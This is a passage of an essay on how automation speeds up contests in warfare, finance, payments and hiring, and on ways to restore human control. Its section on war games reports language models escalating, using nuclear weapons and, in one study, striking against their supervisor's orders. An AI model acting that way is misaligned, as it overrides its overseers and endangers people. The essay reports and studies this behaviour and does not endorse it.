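Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders do their careful thinking before the battle. They could sign an "advance control directive" for an autonomous weapon, much as patients sign instructions about the treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Commanders would first practise with the weapon in simulation. A fight that lasts seconds would be slowed down so that they could examine each decision, and a submarine drone's months-long patrol would be sped up so that its supervisors stayed awake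 for the decisions that mattered.

A directive would show who had authorised what. But Devitt accepts that people are morally responsible only for consequences they could reasonably have foreseen, and leaves open whether autonomous weapons are predictable enough to meet that condition. A directive written on 1 April 2003 would probably have ordered Patriot to shoot down ballistic missiles, and the next day the system reported a ballistic missile.

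Simpler limits can hold even when the machine misidentifies an object. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. If Patriot could not fire into a corridor, an aircraft there would be safe from it even if the software misidentified the aircraft. An enemy who found out where the corridor was could also use it to avoid Patriot fire.

### Drones that lose their pilots

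The small attack drones used in Ukraine usually depend on a radio link, which carries video to a pilot and the pilot's commands back. Jammers disrupt this link with radio noise. The last few hundred metres are often the hardest, because the drone drops low and comes close to the jammers protecting its target. Many drones now carry software for that part of the flight. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software tracks it and steers towards it, even if the link fails.

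In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army that went back to manual guidance alone would need about five times as many drones to score the same number of hits: nearly seven per hit, compared with between one and two with the software. In July 2025 the drone software company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year.

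Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 combined human and automatic control. Ukraine said it had used 117 drones, each with its own pilot. Its security service said that some of the drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route.

Both armies also counter jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that unwind a hair-thin glass fibre behind them and send the video through it. No jammer can interrupt that link, so the pilot stays in control until impact. The fibre adds weight, can snag or break, and limits how far the drone can fly. Each drone also still needs a pilot, so an army that wants to fly 1,000 drones at once with 100 pilots has to let software do most of the flying.

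If jamming cuts the link, the pilot can no longer steer, and nobody can call off the attack, even if a child walks up to the vehicle ten seconds before impact. This is still a form of human control because the pilot chose the target, as with the air-to-air missile described at the start. Human control is weaker if the software chooses the target too, because then a person has set only the area, the time and the kind of object to attack.

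Feldman and colleagues expect the success of automated systems to push people first into supervision and finally into the role of a "killswitch operator". They think only a treaty could prevent this. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts, according to the defence news outlet DefenseScoop (December 2026). Creating the command does not determine how much its drones will do without human approval.

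### The crash of 6 May 2010

Traders have more experience than soldiers with automatic systems that react to one another. At 2.32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, with share prices already falling over fears about Greek debt, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. An earlier sale by the same company, in which people entered some of the orders, had taken more than five hours to reach 75,000 contracts, according to the report by the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, as summarised in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

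The program sold more when trading was heavy, as though higher volume always meant that the market could absorb more. For example, if 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 9,000 in the next. If fast traders then doubled the volume by passing contracts among themselves, the program would sell 18,000, even though no new investor wanted them.

Fast traders bought many of the first contracts and soon wanted to sell them. In the 14 seconds from 2.45 and 13 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but finished with only about 200 more than before. The report calls this a "hot-potato" effect. Buying interest had fallen to less than 1 per cent of its level that morning, and the price had dropped by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

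The Chicago exchange's computer then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The exchange's chairman, Duffy (2010), told the US Senate that trading resumed at 1,056.75 points and that the price reached 1,097 within three minutes, a rise of nearly 4 per cent. Five seconds is hardly enough time for a person to understand a crash, even if it is enough to press a button. The pause gave buyers' orders time to arrive, and it worked without anyone deciding at that moment to use it.

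The timing suggests that the pause helped, although this cannot be tested. The mutual fund's program went on selling until about 2.51, while prices were rising. Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, notes that the program sold half of its contracts after 2.45, so the sale alone cannot explain the crash, which also depended on how other traders reacted. Berman, who worked on the official report at the SEC, rejects both the claim that fast traders caused the crash and the claim that they steadied the market. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing orders he never meant to carry out, and said these had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

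### When each firm stops alone

A second crisis hit shares just as the futures contract began to recover. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved too far. When the systems stopped, staff had to work out whether the prices were real or caused by faulty data, and how much money the firm might already have lost. Many firms stopped trading altogether.

Some switched to trading by hand, which was a real test of returning to human speed while others stayed automatic. Trading volume had risen nearly tenfold, so those trading by hand could not cover all their usual shares, but they could choose to cover fewer and keep trading.

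So many firms withdrew that some orders to sell found no serious bids and matched with quotes that market makers had posted only to satisfy a rule, at prices such as one cent. Other shares traded at $100,000. Even Procter & Gamble, one of America's largest companies, was down 23 per cent in one minute and 36 per cent in the next. Berman calculates that $25 million of buying at the first price would have absorbed those sales, but nobody in the market offered it.

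Berman compares the firms to spectators in a stadium, who can all see the game if everyone sits or everyone stands, but not if half sit and half stand. When a firm paused its own trading, it protected itself but left fewer buyers for everyone else. The Chicago exchange's pause applied to all traders in the contract at once.

That evening the exchanges and the industry's own regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2.40 p.m. The cancellations did not cover an investor who had sold at a 59 per cent loss.

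### Decisions made on a quiet day

Within weeks the SEC approved circuit breakers for individual shares. If a share's price moved by 10 per cent in five minutes, every US exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes. The pause was automatic, but people had chosen the thresholds when no crash was under way and could change them afterwards. The breakers stopped trading in about a dozen shares in the first few months, and regulators used those cases to plan a better version, which keeps a share's price within a moving band and pauses trading only if the price stays at the edge of the band.

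A circuit breaker works well only if people set the right threshold for triggering it. The United States already had a market-wide breaker in 2010, but prices did not fall far enough to trigger it. A breaker that is too sensitive also causes problems. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds, and traders struggled to price funds that held paused shares.

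Longer pauses let people make the decisions again. In March 2020 the market-wide breaker, which regulators had by then made more sensitive, stopped all US share trading for 15 minutes on each of four days. Traders had time to read the news, telephone clients and decide what to do.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 a fault at Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of US share trading, tested both the new circuit breakers and the firm's own controls. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that a technician had installed new software on seven of the firm's eight order-handling computers but missed the eighth, which still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program was supposed to stop buying or selling once it had filled a customer's order, but a later change had disconnected the part that counted the shares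 traded.

When the market opened, 212 small customer orders reached the eighth computer, which sent millions of orders to the exchanges and made 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, an average of about $170,000 a second.

Knight's staff were watching the whole time, and senior staff saw the unwanted shares piling up soon after the market opened. Their screen did not show the firm's limits or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's system had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the opening, but nobody acted on them. The technicians had no written instructions for disconnecting the system, so they tried to repair it as it traded. They removed the new software from the seven computers that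 were working properly, and those began making the same mistake.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected these shares, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. At the average rate, the account would have exceeded the limit in less than a second. An automatic cut-off at that point would have saved the company even if no one understood the fault. US rules already required such controls, and Knight's own reviewers had concluded that the company complied.

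The new circuit breakers did help other investors. Mary Schapiro, then head of the SEC, said that they had halted trading in some of the affected shares and that exchanges had followed clear rules on which trades to cancel (CMS's *SEC* (2012) reprints her remarks). For a share priced at $25 or less, for example, exchanges could cancel a trade only if its price was at least 10 per cent away from the price that triggered the breaker, as Financial Planning's *Schapiro* explains. Most of Knight's trades were too close to normal prices to qualify. The breakers measured the price of each share, not the total that one firm had bet, so they could not protect Knight from its own trades. Knight merged with another trading firm the following year.

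### Could weapons start a flash war?

Scharre has used the 2010 crash to warn of a "flash war", in which opposing automatic weapons react to one another and start a conflict that no leader chose. This would be an accidental start to the hyperwar that Allen and Husain imagined. Each side's weapons might work exactly as designed, as the mutual fund's program did.

Suppose two countries patrol a border with armed drones, and one second after each shot, the other side's drones fire an average of 1.5 shots in reply. A faulty sensor makes one drone fire once. Twenty seconds later, the drones are firing about 3,300 shots a second. If both sides answered each shot with an average of half a shot, the exchange would die out after about two shots in total. But caution doesn't make a country safe if its rival responds heavily, because growth depends on the two response rates multiplied together. If one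 country answers each shot with an average of half a shot and the other answers with three, the firing still grows by 50% with every full exchange. Neither government can predict this without knowing the other's rule.

The Chicago exchange could stop every trader at once, but no authority has that power over two opposing armies. Nor can anyone cancel the results of a battle the same evening, the way some trades were cancelled after the crash.

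Secrecy would make matters worse. Berman's team had legal powers, the cooperation of the exchanges and more than 20 interviewers, and still needed three months to assemble the share-trading data. Armies, by contrast, hide how their weapons' decision-making works. Feldman and colleagues expect each side to search for weaknesses in the other's AI and provoke it into mistakes. Rendall and colleagues add that a country could enter a confrontation unaware that a rival had already compromised its systems in a secret cyberattack.

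When a market crashes, buyers also have a reason to step in and can help stop the fall, since anyone who trusts a very low price can make money by buying. A country that has just come under fire has no similar reason to calm things down, except fear of what might follow.

In other ways, war is slower than trading. Drones run out of ammunition, and a cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second needs nearly seven minutes to cover 100 kilometres. Phalanx can't start a war between two ships 20 kilometres apart, because it can't fire that far. The danger is greater at short range, or in computer networks, where attacks arrive almost instantly.

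Governments have sometimes used those extra minutes well. In March 2022 India accidentally launched a supersonic cruise missile that landed more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's air force tracked it, and Pakistan protested but did not fire back. An automatic system programmed to answer any missile with another would have fired back based on the same radar track.

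A country can build a circuit breaker into its own weapons. Suppose one side in the border example limits its drones to ten shots in total until a person approves more. The firing then stops after seven seconds and about 25 shots, because the rival's drones fire only in response to shots. The limit stops an accidental exchange even if the rival has no limit. In a deliberate attack, however, the drones would have to wait for approval while the enemy kept firing, and an enemy who learned of the limit could plan around it. Commanders could set a higher limit for drones defending themselves than for drones attacking across the border, or seek common limits through the international talks on autonomous weapons.

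### War games with AI leaders

A limit that requires a person's approval gives less protection if the person passes the question to an AI adviser. Fujimoto and Benz describe war games in which Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested how five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, behave as national leaders. In each game, one model played all eight invented countries. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from actions ranging from messages and trade negotiations to cyberattacks, invasion and nuclear strikes. Another model described the consequences. Some games began peacefully, while others began with an invasion or a cyberattack.

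All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. They chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but most occasionally launched a violent or nuclear attack. Those games had no human players for comparison. In a separate study, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The two groups broadly agreed, but differed significantly on individual decisions.

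The worry remains with newer models. In a study published in early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the kind meant for the battlefield. The models may have treated the exercise as a game or a story, since nobody could die. Human players also take risks in war games that they might not take in office. The results are a reason not to let such models command weapons, but we cannot use them to estimate how often a real crisis would go wrong.

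These games test judgement more than speed, because each turn stood for a day or more, which is long enough for a president to decide without a machine. They are more relevant to the stop control. Xu and colleagues (2025) ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models, and Fujimoto and Benz report that some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. Models that reasoned better were not safer. An order to stop is therefore a weak control if the machine that receives it can still fire. In 2010 the Chicago exchange stopped accepting trades instead of asking the trading programs to stop selling. A weapon's stop control could work in the same way, by cutting power to the launcher.

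## Can every side be slowed at once?

Several stock exchanges have used their control over access to trading to make speed less valuable, and British banks can now hold suspicious payments for days. Governments, by contrast, have spent more than ten years discussing autonomous weapons without agreeing on binding limits.

### Thirty-eight miles of cable

IEX, a US exchange approved in 2016, delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds by sending it through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable. IEX's own computer receives prices from other exchanges without this delay. If those prices suggest that a quote on IEX is about to become outdated, software changes or cancels the quote while a sniper's order is still in the coil. The coil alone would change little, because market makers' messages go through it too, and a sniper who entered it 5 microseconds ahead of a market maker would still be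 5 microseconds ahead at the other end.

Information takes 185 to 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey, according to Judge Rosenbaum (2026) in *Citadel Securities LLC versus U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*. Even an order that reached IEX's coil instantly would spend 350 microseconds inside it, so news from the most distant exchange would reach IEX 9 microseconds before the order left the coil.

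At first IEX used this system only for orders that it did not display publicly. In 2020 the SEC allowed it to protect displayed quotes as well. IEX had shown that 24 per cent of its trading took place in the roughly 1.6 seconds of the day (0.007 per cent) when its software detected an imminent price change. The trading firm Citadel Securities challenged the SEC's decision, and in 2022 an appeals court accepted IEX's figures as evidence of sniping.

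The best evidence on costs comes from IEX's conversion in 2016 from a private trading venue into an exchange. IEX moved shares over in alphabetical order of their symbols, so for a while some shares traded under the new arrangement and others did not, for reasons unrelated to their trading costs. In *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, Hu (2018) compared the two groups and found that costs fell on average, and fell most for shares that IEX already traded heavily. Market makers also lost less to traders who were faster or better informed.

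The effect on the accuracy of prices was mixed. Prices reflected news more efficiently on average, but in the shares that IEX traded most, price movements became easier to predict from earlier ones, which suggests that those prices were reflecting some news more slowly. Hu could not fully separate the effect of the delay from the other effects of IEX becoming an exchange. Markets Media's *SEC's Hu Says IEX Helps Market Quality* (2018) reports that traders also sent fewer orders meant to sweep several exchanges at once. Hu thinks this may explain part of the improvement.

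IEX has grown slowly. In the third quarter of 2026 it handled just over 4 per cent of US share trading, or about 8.5 per cent of trading on exchanges, according to OCC (2026), the company that settles US options trades. Budish and colleagues' theory predicts that investors would move in large numbers to a single exchange that ended sniping. IEX is an imperfect test, since it still handles orders one at a time and left displayed quotes unprotected for its first four years. Even so, after ten years IEX has not forced the largest exchanges to copy it, despite its lower costs.

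### Whom the delay favours

In 2025 IEX asked to extend the system to options, which give their owners the right to buy or sell a share at a set price by a set date. US exchanges list around 11,000 shares and similar securities but 1.5 million options. When one share's price moves, a market maker may have to change hundreds or thousands of quotes, and snipers can trade against any it has not yet updated.

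One options firm told the SEC that it spent at least $10 million a year just to reduce its losses to snipers. Another, Volant Trading, said the cost of this "arms race" had driven it out of the business. Pessimists predict this kind of displacement, whereas slower firms in London had stayed in the market. However, both options firms were trying to influence the SEC's decision, and Volant already used fast machines but could not afford faster ones. IEX also gathered figures showing that the number of options market makers had dropped sharply in ten years while their spreads had nearly doubled, but these figures do not prove that sniping was the cause.

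The SEC approved the plan, and Citadel, which accounts for about 30 per cent of US trading in options on shares, went to court again. It objected mainly that the protection works in one direction. Suppose a market maker offers to sell an option for $2.00 and news raises its value to $2.10. IEX withdraws or raises the offer before a buyer's order gets through the coil. If the news instead cuts the value to $1.90, IEX leaves the offer alone and the buyer pays $2.00. Citadel called this a "rigged game" that brokers could not avoid, because US rules make them send orders to whichever exchange displays the best price.

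The buyer in the second case would also pay $2.00 on any other exchange. IEX changes only the first case, where a fast buyer would otherwise have made 10 cents at the market maker's expense. An ordinary investor whose order arrived at that moment would miss the 10 cents too. IEX calculated that its software would affect quotes for less than 0.001 per cent of the trading day on average, or about a quarter of a second, though for some options it could reach 0.2 per cent, or 47 seconds.

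Citadel argued that the SEC should have looked at the proportion of orders affected instead of the proportion of time. It had a point, since a quarter of IEX's stock trading once fell within 1.6 seconds of the day. Rosenbaum answered that snipers aim for those moments, so more effective protection will affect more orders. Deciding between them would require knowing who sends the orders. Citadel offered no evidence that ordinary investors trade most actively in the same millionths of a second as snipers.

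On 29 May 2026 the court rejected all of Citadel's objections. The law forbids unfair discrimination between traders. The judges accepted that market makers could receive special protection because they must quote prices continuously and everyone benefits when those prices are better. But the judges considered only whether the SEC had reasonable grounds for its decision, so the ruling does not establish that the system will make options cheaper. IEX opened its options exchange on 2 October 2026, and two months of trading is too little to tell whether spreads have narrowed.

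### Other delays, and Taiwan's auctions

Details that look minor can reverse the effect of a speed bump. On TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, fast market makers could watch an investor buy shares elsewhere and cancel their own quotes on Alpha before the investor's delayed order arrived, so the investor found fewer shares for sale than the screen had shown. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) describes two studies of Alpha's speed bump. Chen, Foley and colleagues found that trading became harder across the Canadian market, while Anderson, Andrews and colleagues found no market-wide effect.

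A delay may even increase spending on speed. *Exchanges with Intentional Delays* (Aoyagi, 2021) presents a model in which a longer delay can make fast traders want speed more. An exchange that sold fast connections might then profit from imposing a delay.

The one large trial of batch auctions was a switch away from them. Until March 2020, Taiwan's stock exchange was the only one of the world's 20 largest that relied on them, holding an auction for each stock about every five seconds. On 23 March, after a decade of preparation, it began handling orders one at a time. Taipei Times (2020) reported that the exchange expected trading to become more efficient, while some traders were nervous about a new system during a market collapse.

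If sniping works as Budish and colleagues say, the switch should have made trading more expensive, and for the most traded shares it did. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, followed Taiwan's 100 largest companies for nine months and used South Korean shares to allow for the effects of the pandemic. Market makers' losses from price moves in the 15 seconds after each trade grew substantially. Their other costs and profits shrank by less, so investors paid more overall. The two changes cancelled out in the least traded of the 100 shares. Prices did not become clearly more or less accurate.

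Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) looked at the same switch and concluded that investors had gained. Over the following year, the number of shares on offer near the market price more than doubled, and for the 30 most traded shares it rose four- or fivefold. The company profits from continuous trading, and some of its other figures are weaker than they look:

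| Claimed effect of the switch | How Citadel Securities got it | A closer look |
|---|---|---|
| **15% more trading** | Taiwan's volume rose 95%, Hong Kong's 80% | About 8% more than if Taiwan had matched Hong Kong's growth |
| **18% less volatility** | Taiwan's fell 5.5%, Hong Kong's rose 12.5% | Most of the difference comes from Hong Kong |
| **Spreads narrower by up to NT$1.36 billion a year** | Estimated partly from two-minute price swings | About NT$20 for every NT$1 million traded |

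Both studies can be right about what they measured, because a market can have more shares on offer while an investor who buys a few at once pays slightly more for them. Indriawan and colleagues are more convincing on cost because they used the trades themselves to estimate what buyers and sellers paid, whereas Citadel Securities inferred it from price movements. Neither study tested auctions as frequent as those Budish and colleagues propose.

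Exchanges earn more when people trade more, so Taiwan's exchange had good reason to be pleased with the switch whoever was right. Its *Future work plans of the TWSE* (2021) lists the switch among the year's achievements and reports that traders were placing nearly 50 per cent more orders. Indriawan and colleagues also found more trading, and think that snipers probably accounted for the increase. A rule can therefore suit the exchange while costing investors money. In the United States, only one operator, Cboe, had won permission for batch auctions by 2021, and it planned to hold them alongside ordinary trading on one of its smaller exchanges.

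### Slower machines are still machines

None of these measures puts people back in charge of trades. IEX's delay would have to be about 600 times as long to give a person time to press a button. IEX also uses software to determine when a quote is outdated, which adds another automatic decision to those traders' machines were already making. If these measures worked, a market maker could stay in business with a less expensive computer.

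Taiwan's five-second auctions left people time to press a button, but hardly enough to read a company's results and work out what its shares were worth. A program could do that for hundreds of companies before the auction closed. An exchange that wanted people to compete with programs on equal terms would have to hold auctions hours apart, and investors who needed to sell sooner would go elsewhere.

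The evidence from IEX and Taiwan suggests that a well-designed rule can cut what investors pay for the race. Traders who cannot stop using machines can still avoid spending ever more on them.

### Payments that can wait until Friday

Banks can delay suspicious payments long enough for people to look into them. Most transfers between British bank accounts arrive within seconds, and before 30 October 2024 a bank had to complete or refuse even a suspicious one by the end of the next working day. It can now take up to 72 hours longer if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer and needs time to contact the customer or the police. This means a bank can hold a transfer ordered on Monday until the end of Friday. The bank must normally tell the customer why, and must cover any interest or charges that the delay causes.

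Suppose a bank handles a million transfers a day, and its software flags one in a thousand as suspicious. If each flagged transfer takes 15 minutes to investigate, 32 employees can review all 1,000 in a working day. Software still does the first sorting, but people decide the cases that matter most. No number of employees could do this if the money had to leave within ten seconds.

Delaying a payment is especially useful against fraudsters who persuade customers to send the money themselves, for example by posing as the bank or a romantic partner. Passwords and codes don't prevent this, because the real customer is authorizing the payment. In three days the customer might talk to a relative or have second thoughts. She might also assure the bank that everything is fine, because the fraudster has told her what to say.

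No good measurement yet exists of how much fraud the British rule prevents. Losses to this kind of fraud fell by 2 per cent in 2024, to about £451 million, and were 12 per cent higher in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, according to the trade body UK Finance. The rise does not show that the delays failed, since losses might have risen further without them. Another rule also confuses the comparison. It began three weeks before the power to delay payments and made banks repay most victims up to £85,000, which gave banks a reason to stop more payments whether or not they had extra time.

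The European Union has required banks to make faster payments available. Banks in the euro area have had to be able to receive instant transfers in euros since January 2025 and to send them since October 2025. The money must arrive within ten seconds, at any hour, and the bank may not charge more than it does for an ordinary transfer. These rules help a shopkeeper waiting to be paid, but they also create a need for machine speed, because a bank has to finish checking an instant payment for fraud before a person could look at it.

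Lawmakers tried to make up for the lost time by having decisions made before the payment. A European bank must compare the recipient's name with the account number and warn the customer of a mismatch before she approves the transfer. Customers can set their own limits on instant payments. Banks also check their customers against the EU's sanctions lists at least once a day, so they don't have to do it during the ten seconds.

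These checks do not help much once stolen money has left the victim's account. A thief with accounts at five banks could move it through all of them in less than a minute, and an investigator would have to ask each bank in turn where it went. Customers can still choose an ordinary transfer, which may take until the next working day, but a fraudster will tell them not to. A delay protects customers best if the person giving the instructions cannot switch it off.

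### Armies without an exchange

States have no equivalent of IEX's coil, so they can slow a military race only by agreement. On 21 November 2026, at the end of a conference in Geneva, they agreed to keep working on rules for autonomous weapons. A group of government experts will draft an international text in 2027 and 2028. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that governments will decide only afterwards whether the text should be legally binding.

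Austria, Brazil and five other countries wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons at once, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported a treaty or were open to one. But the talks take place under a weapons convention with 128 members, any one of which can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary rules. Russia raised procedural objections and held that the laws of war already cover these weapons.

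ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the Red Cross regretted the outcome, while the UN's disarmament chief called it a "significant achievement". Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Activists say armies have already used drones that can strike on their own in a few places, but not widely, so a text agreed in 2028 could still come before they are in wide use.

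The 98 states could write a treaty without the others, as governments did with landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties. Such a treaty may make a weapon less respectable, but it does not slow the countries most likely to race, and it can put its members at a disadvantage. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) warns more generally that states enforce arms control mostly by responding in kind, so one country's defection gives others a reason to follow.

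American and Chinese leaders have come closer to agreement on human control than the talks in Geneva suggest. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". According to China's account, quoted by Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement included this.

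A promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control is easier to keep than one covering drones, because each country would want to keep it even if the other did not. No president wants a software fault to start a nuclear war. Armies have the opposite incentive with drones, since one that insists on human control may lose most of its drones to jamming.

### What an inspector could see

A promise to keep people in control of ordinary weapons is also very hard to check. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors, by contrast, rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can confirm. For example, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked similar in its closed container. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so American inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons coming through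 the container wall.

Inspectors would have no similar way to tell whether a weapon waits for human approval. A Patriot battery has the same radar, launchers and missiles in automatic mode as in semi-automatic mode, and its crew can switch between the two. An inspector who watched a drone operator approve every shot one day would not know whether the drone would wait for approval the next. An army could also use a software update to remove the approval step from thousands of drones after the inspectors left.

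Reading the software would not settle the matter. An army is unlikely to show a rival the code that decides what its weapons attack, since the rival would search it for weaknesses, and the weapon might run different code from what the inspector was shown. If a neural network chooses the targets, even its makers may be unable to predict what it will do. Fujimoto and Benz say that the methods researchers are developing to explain such networks' decisions cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

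Inspectors might do better to look for things that are slow to change. If an army has 10,000 attack drones but has trained only 200 pilots, it is probably not planning to have a person approve each strike. Countries could also ban weapons built without a radio link that lets a person stop them, or limit the number of drones at a border. These measures would catch some preparations for fully automatic war, but not an army that trained enough pilots and then let its drones strike without their approval.

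The ease of switching helps restraint in one way. A country that switched its drones to automatic mode would lose its advantage as soon as its rival did the same, which might take minutes, whereas secretly building nuclear missiles could give it a lead that took years to close. The prospect of being copied quickly also helps to keep exchanges to their old rule. But an exchange has to announce a rule change, while an army might learn that its enemy had stopped waiting for human approval only when the drones arrived. By then it might have lost the weapons it needed to respond.

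## Will AI carry the race into slower domains?

A recruiter can take a week to review a job application and a court can take months to decide a lawsuit, so the contests AI is now entering seldom depend on reaction time. They can still depend on volume, because AI lets one person send hundreds of applications, appeals or bug reports that somebody else has to read.

### Four conditions for lock-in

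Judging by the older cases, defenders in a slower domain will probably be unable to return to human speed if four conditions hold: opponents gain at each other's expense, automation makes their moves much cheaper or faster, the defender must answer every move, and no gatekeeper is both able and willing to charge for moves, limit them or change the rules. Spam meets all four. People kept more of the work where one condition was missing. Long-term investors, for example, can ignore nearly everything that fast traders do, and Deezer can accept AI-generated tracks without recommending them. A gatekeeper's ability to act is not enough, since stock exchanges could have ended the race for speed but were making money from it.

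This test comes from a few cases with known outcomes, so it needs checking against new ones. In a domain that meets only two or three of the conditions, staff may be exhausted and queues long without anyone having to hand decisions over to machines.

### Job applications

Recruiters handled roughly 100 applications per hire in early 2021 and now handle about 291, according to figures from the recruiting firm Ashby in Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that tools costing about $20 will apply to as many jobs as the buyer wants. If one of these tools sends 500 applications and recruiters spend three minutes on each, it takes up 25 hours of their time.

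Employers have responded with software that sorts applications and conducts first interviews. About 63 per cent of US applicants have had an interview with an AI system, and 38 per cent have abandoned an application because it included one. Only 21 per cent of recruiters were very confident that their systems were not rejecting qualified people.

But an employer does not have to answer every application. Suppose it picks 100 of the 291 at random and has people read only those. On average, the best of the 100 will rank about third among all 291. The employer loses a little by missing the top two, but it may lose as much by using software that rejects good candidates. Employers probably prefer software because it is cheap and looks fairer than a lottery.

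Job seekers have less choice. Someone who sent 50 average applications in early 2021 would need to send about 146 now for the same chance of a job. Applicants who write each one by hand compete with others who generate them automatically, and no applicant can persuade the rest to stop.

AI has also made a well-written application less useful as evidence of ability. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short projects by offering a price and a written proposal. Tailoring a proposal to the job used to take effort, and more capable workers found it easier. A clearly better-tailored proposal raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. After language models spread, employers paid far less attention to tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the worker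 would finish the job.

Galdin and Silbert then used data from before language models to simulate a market in which proposals were worthless. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Average wages fell by 5 per cent, partly because workers could compete only on price. Employers were about as well off as before, since lower wages roughly made up for less able workers.

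The real market has changed less than the simulated one. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied nearly six million bids from around April 2023, when Freelancer.com gave some members a tool that wrote cover letters. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52 per cent. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with replies rose by 22 per cent. They found no change in overall hiring or wages, though the study covered only the first five months. Reputation is harder to fake than a letter, but relying on it favours established workers over newcomers.

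Freelancer.com can act as a gatekeeper because it limits each worker's bids. Free members get 6 bids a month, while those who pay $8.95 get 100 and the writing tool. The limit stops any one worker from bidding on every job, but the company earns more when workers feel they must bid more. Exchanges had a similar reason to keep selling faster connections.

AI interviews can also help both sides. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel at a firm that received 70,884 applications. The researchers randomly assigned most of the eligible applicants to a human or an AI interviewer. Those interviewed by AI were more likely to receive a job offer, start work and stay through the first weeks. Human recruiters still evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire.

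Other employers, including Google, Cisco and McKinsey, have reintroduced face-to-face interviews for some jobs, according to Axios' *Companies embrace in-person interviews to dodge the chatbots* (2025). In heise online's *Cheating with AI*, the head of one recruiting firm estimates that a third of its corporate clients now ask for such interviews, up from about 5 per cent a year earlier. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for programmers, quotes a hiring manager in India whose company stopped taking applications through its job postings. These employers were able to return to human methods on their own, even though their competitors used screening software.

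### Insurance denials and appeals

In American health insurance, hospitals and doctors use AI to prepare bills, insurers use it to review and refuse them, and patients use it to appeal refusals. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), a KLRD briefing for Kansas legislators, cites a 2025 survey of AI use at 93 insurance companies in 16 states.

The fight between hospitals and insurers over bills resembles the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a hospital's software adds $40 to the average bill and the insurer's software removes $40, at a cost of $2 a bill to each. Both are $2 a bill worse off than before, but either would lose another $38 by switching its software off alone. Nobody has shown that the real effects cancel exactly. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that insurers' studies attribute higher costs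 to the billing tools, while the toolmakers blame the billing system itself. KFF's *The AI Arms Race in Administrative Health Care* (2026) leaves open whether the tools on either side lower spending or only speed up disputes.

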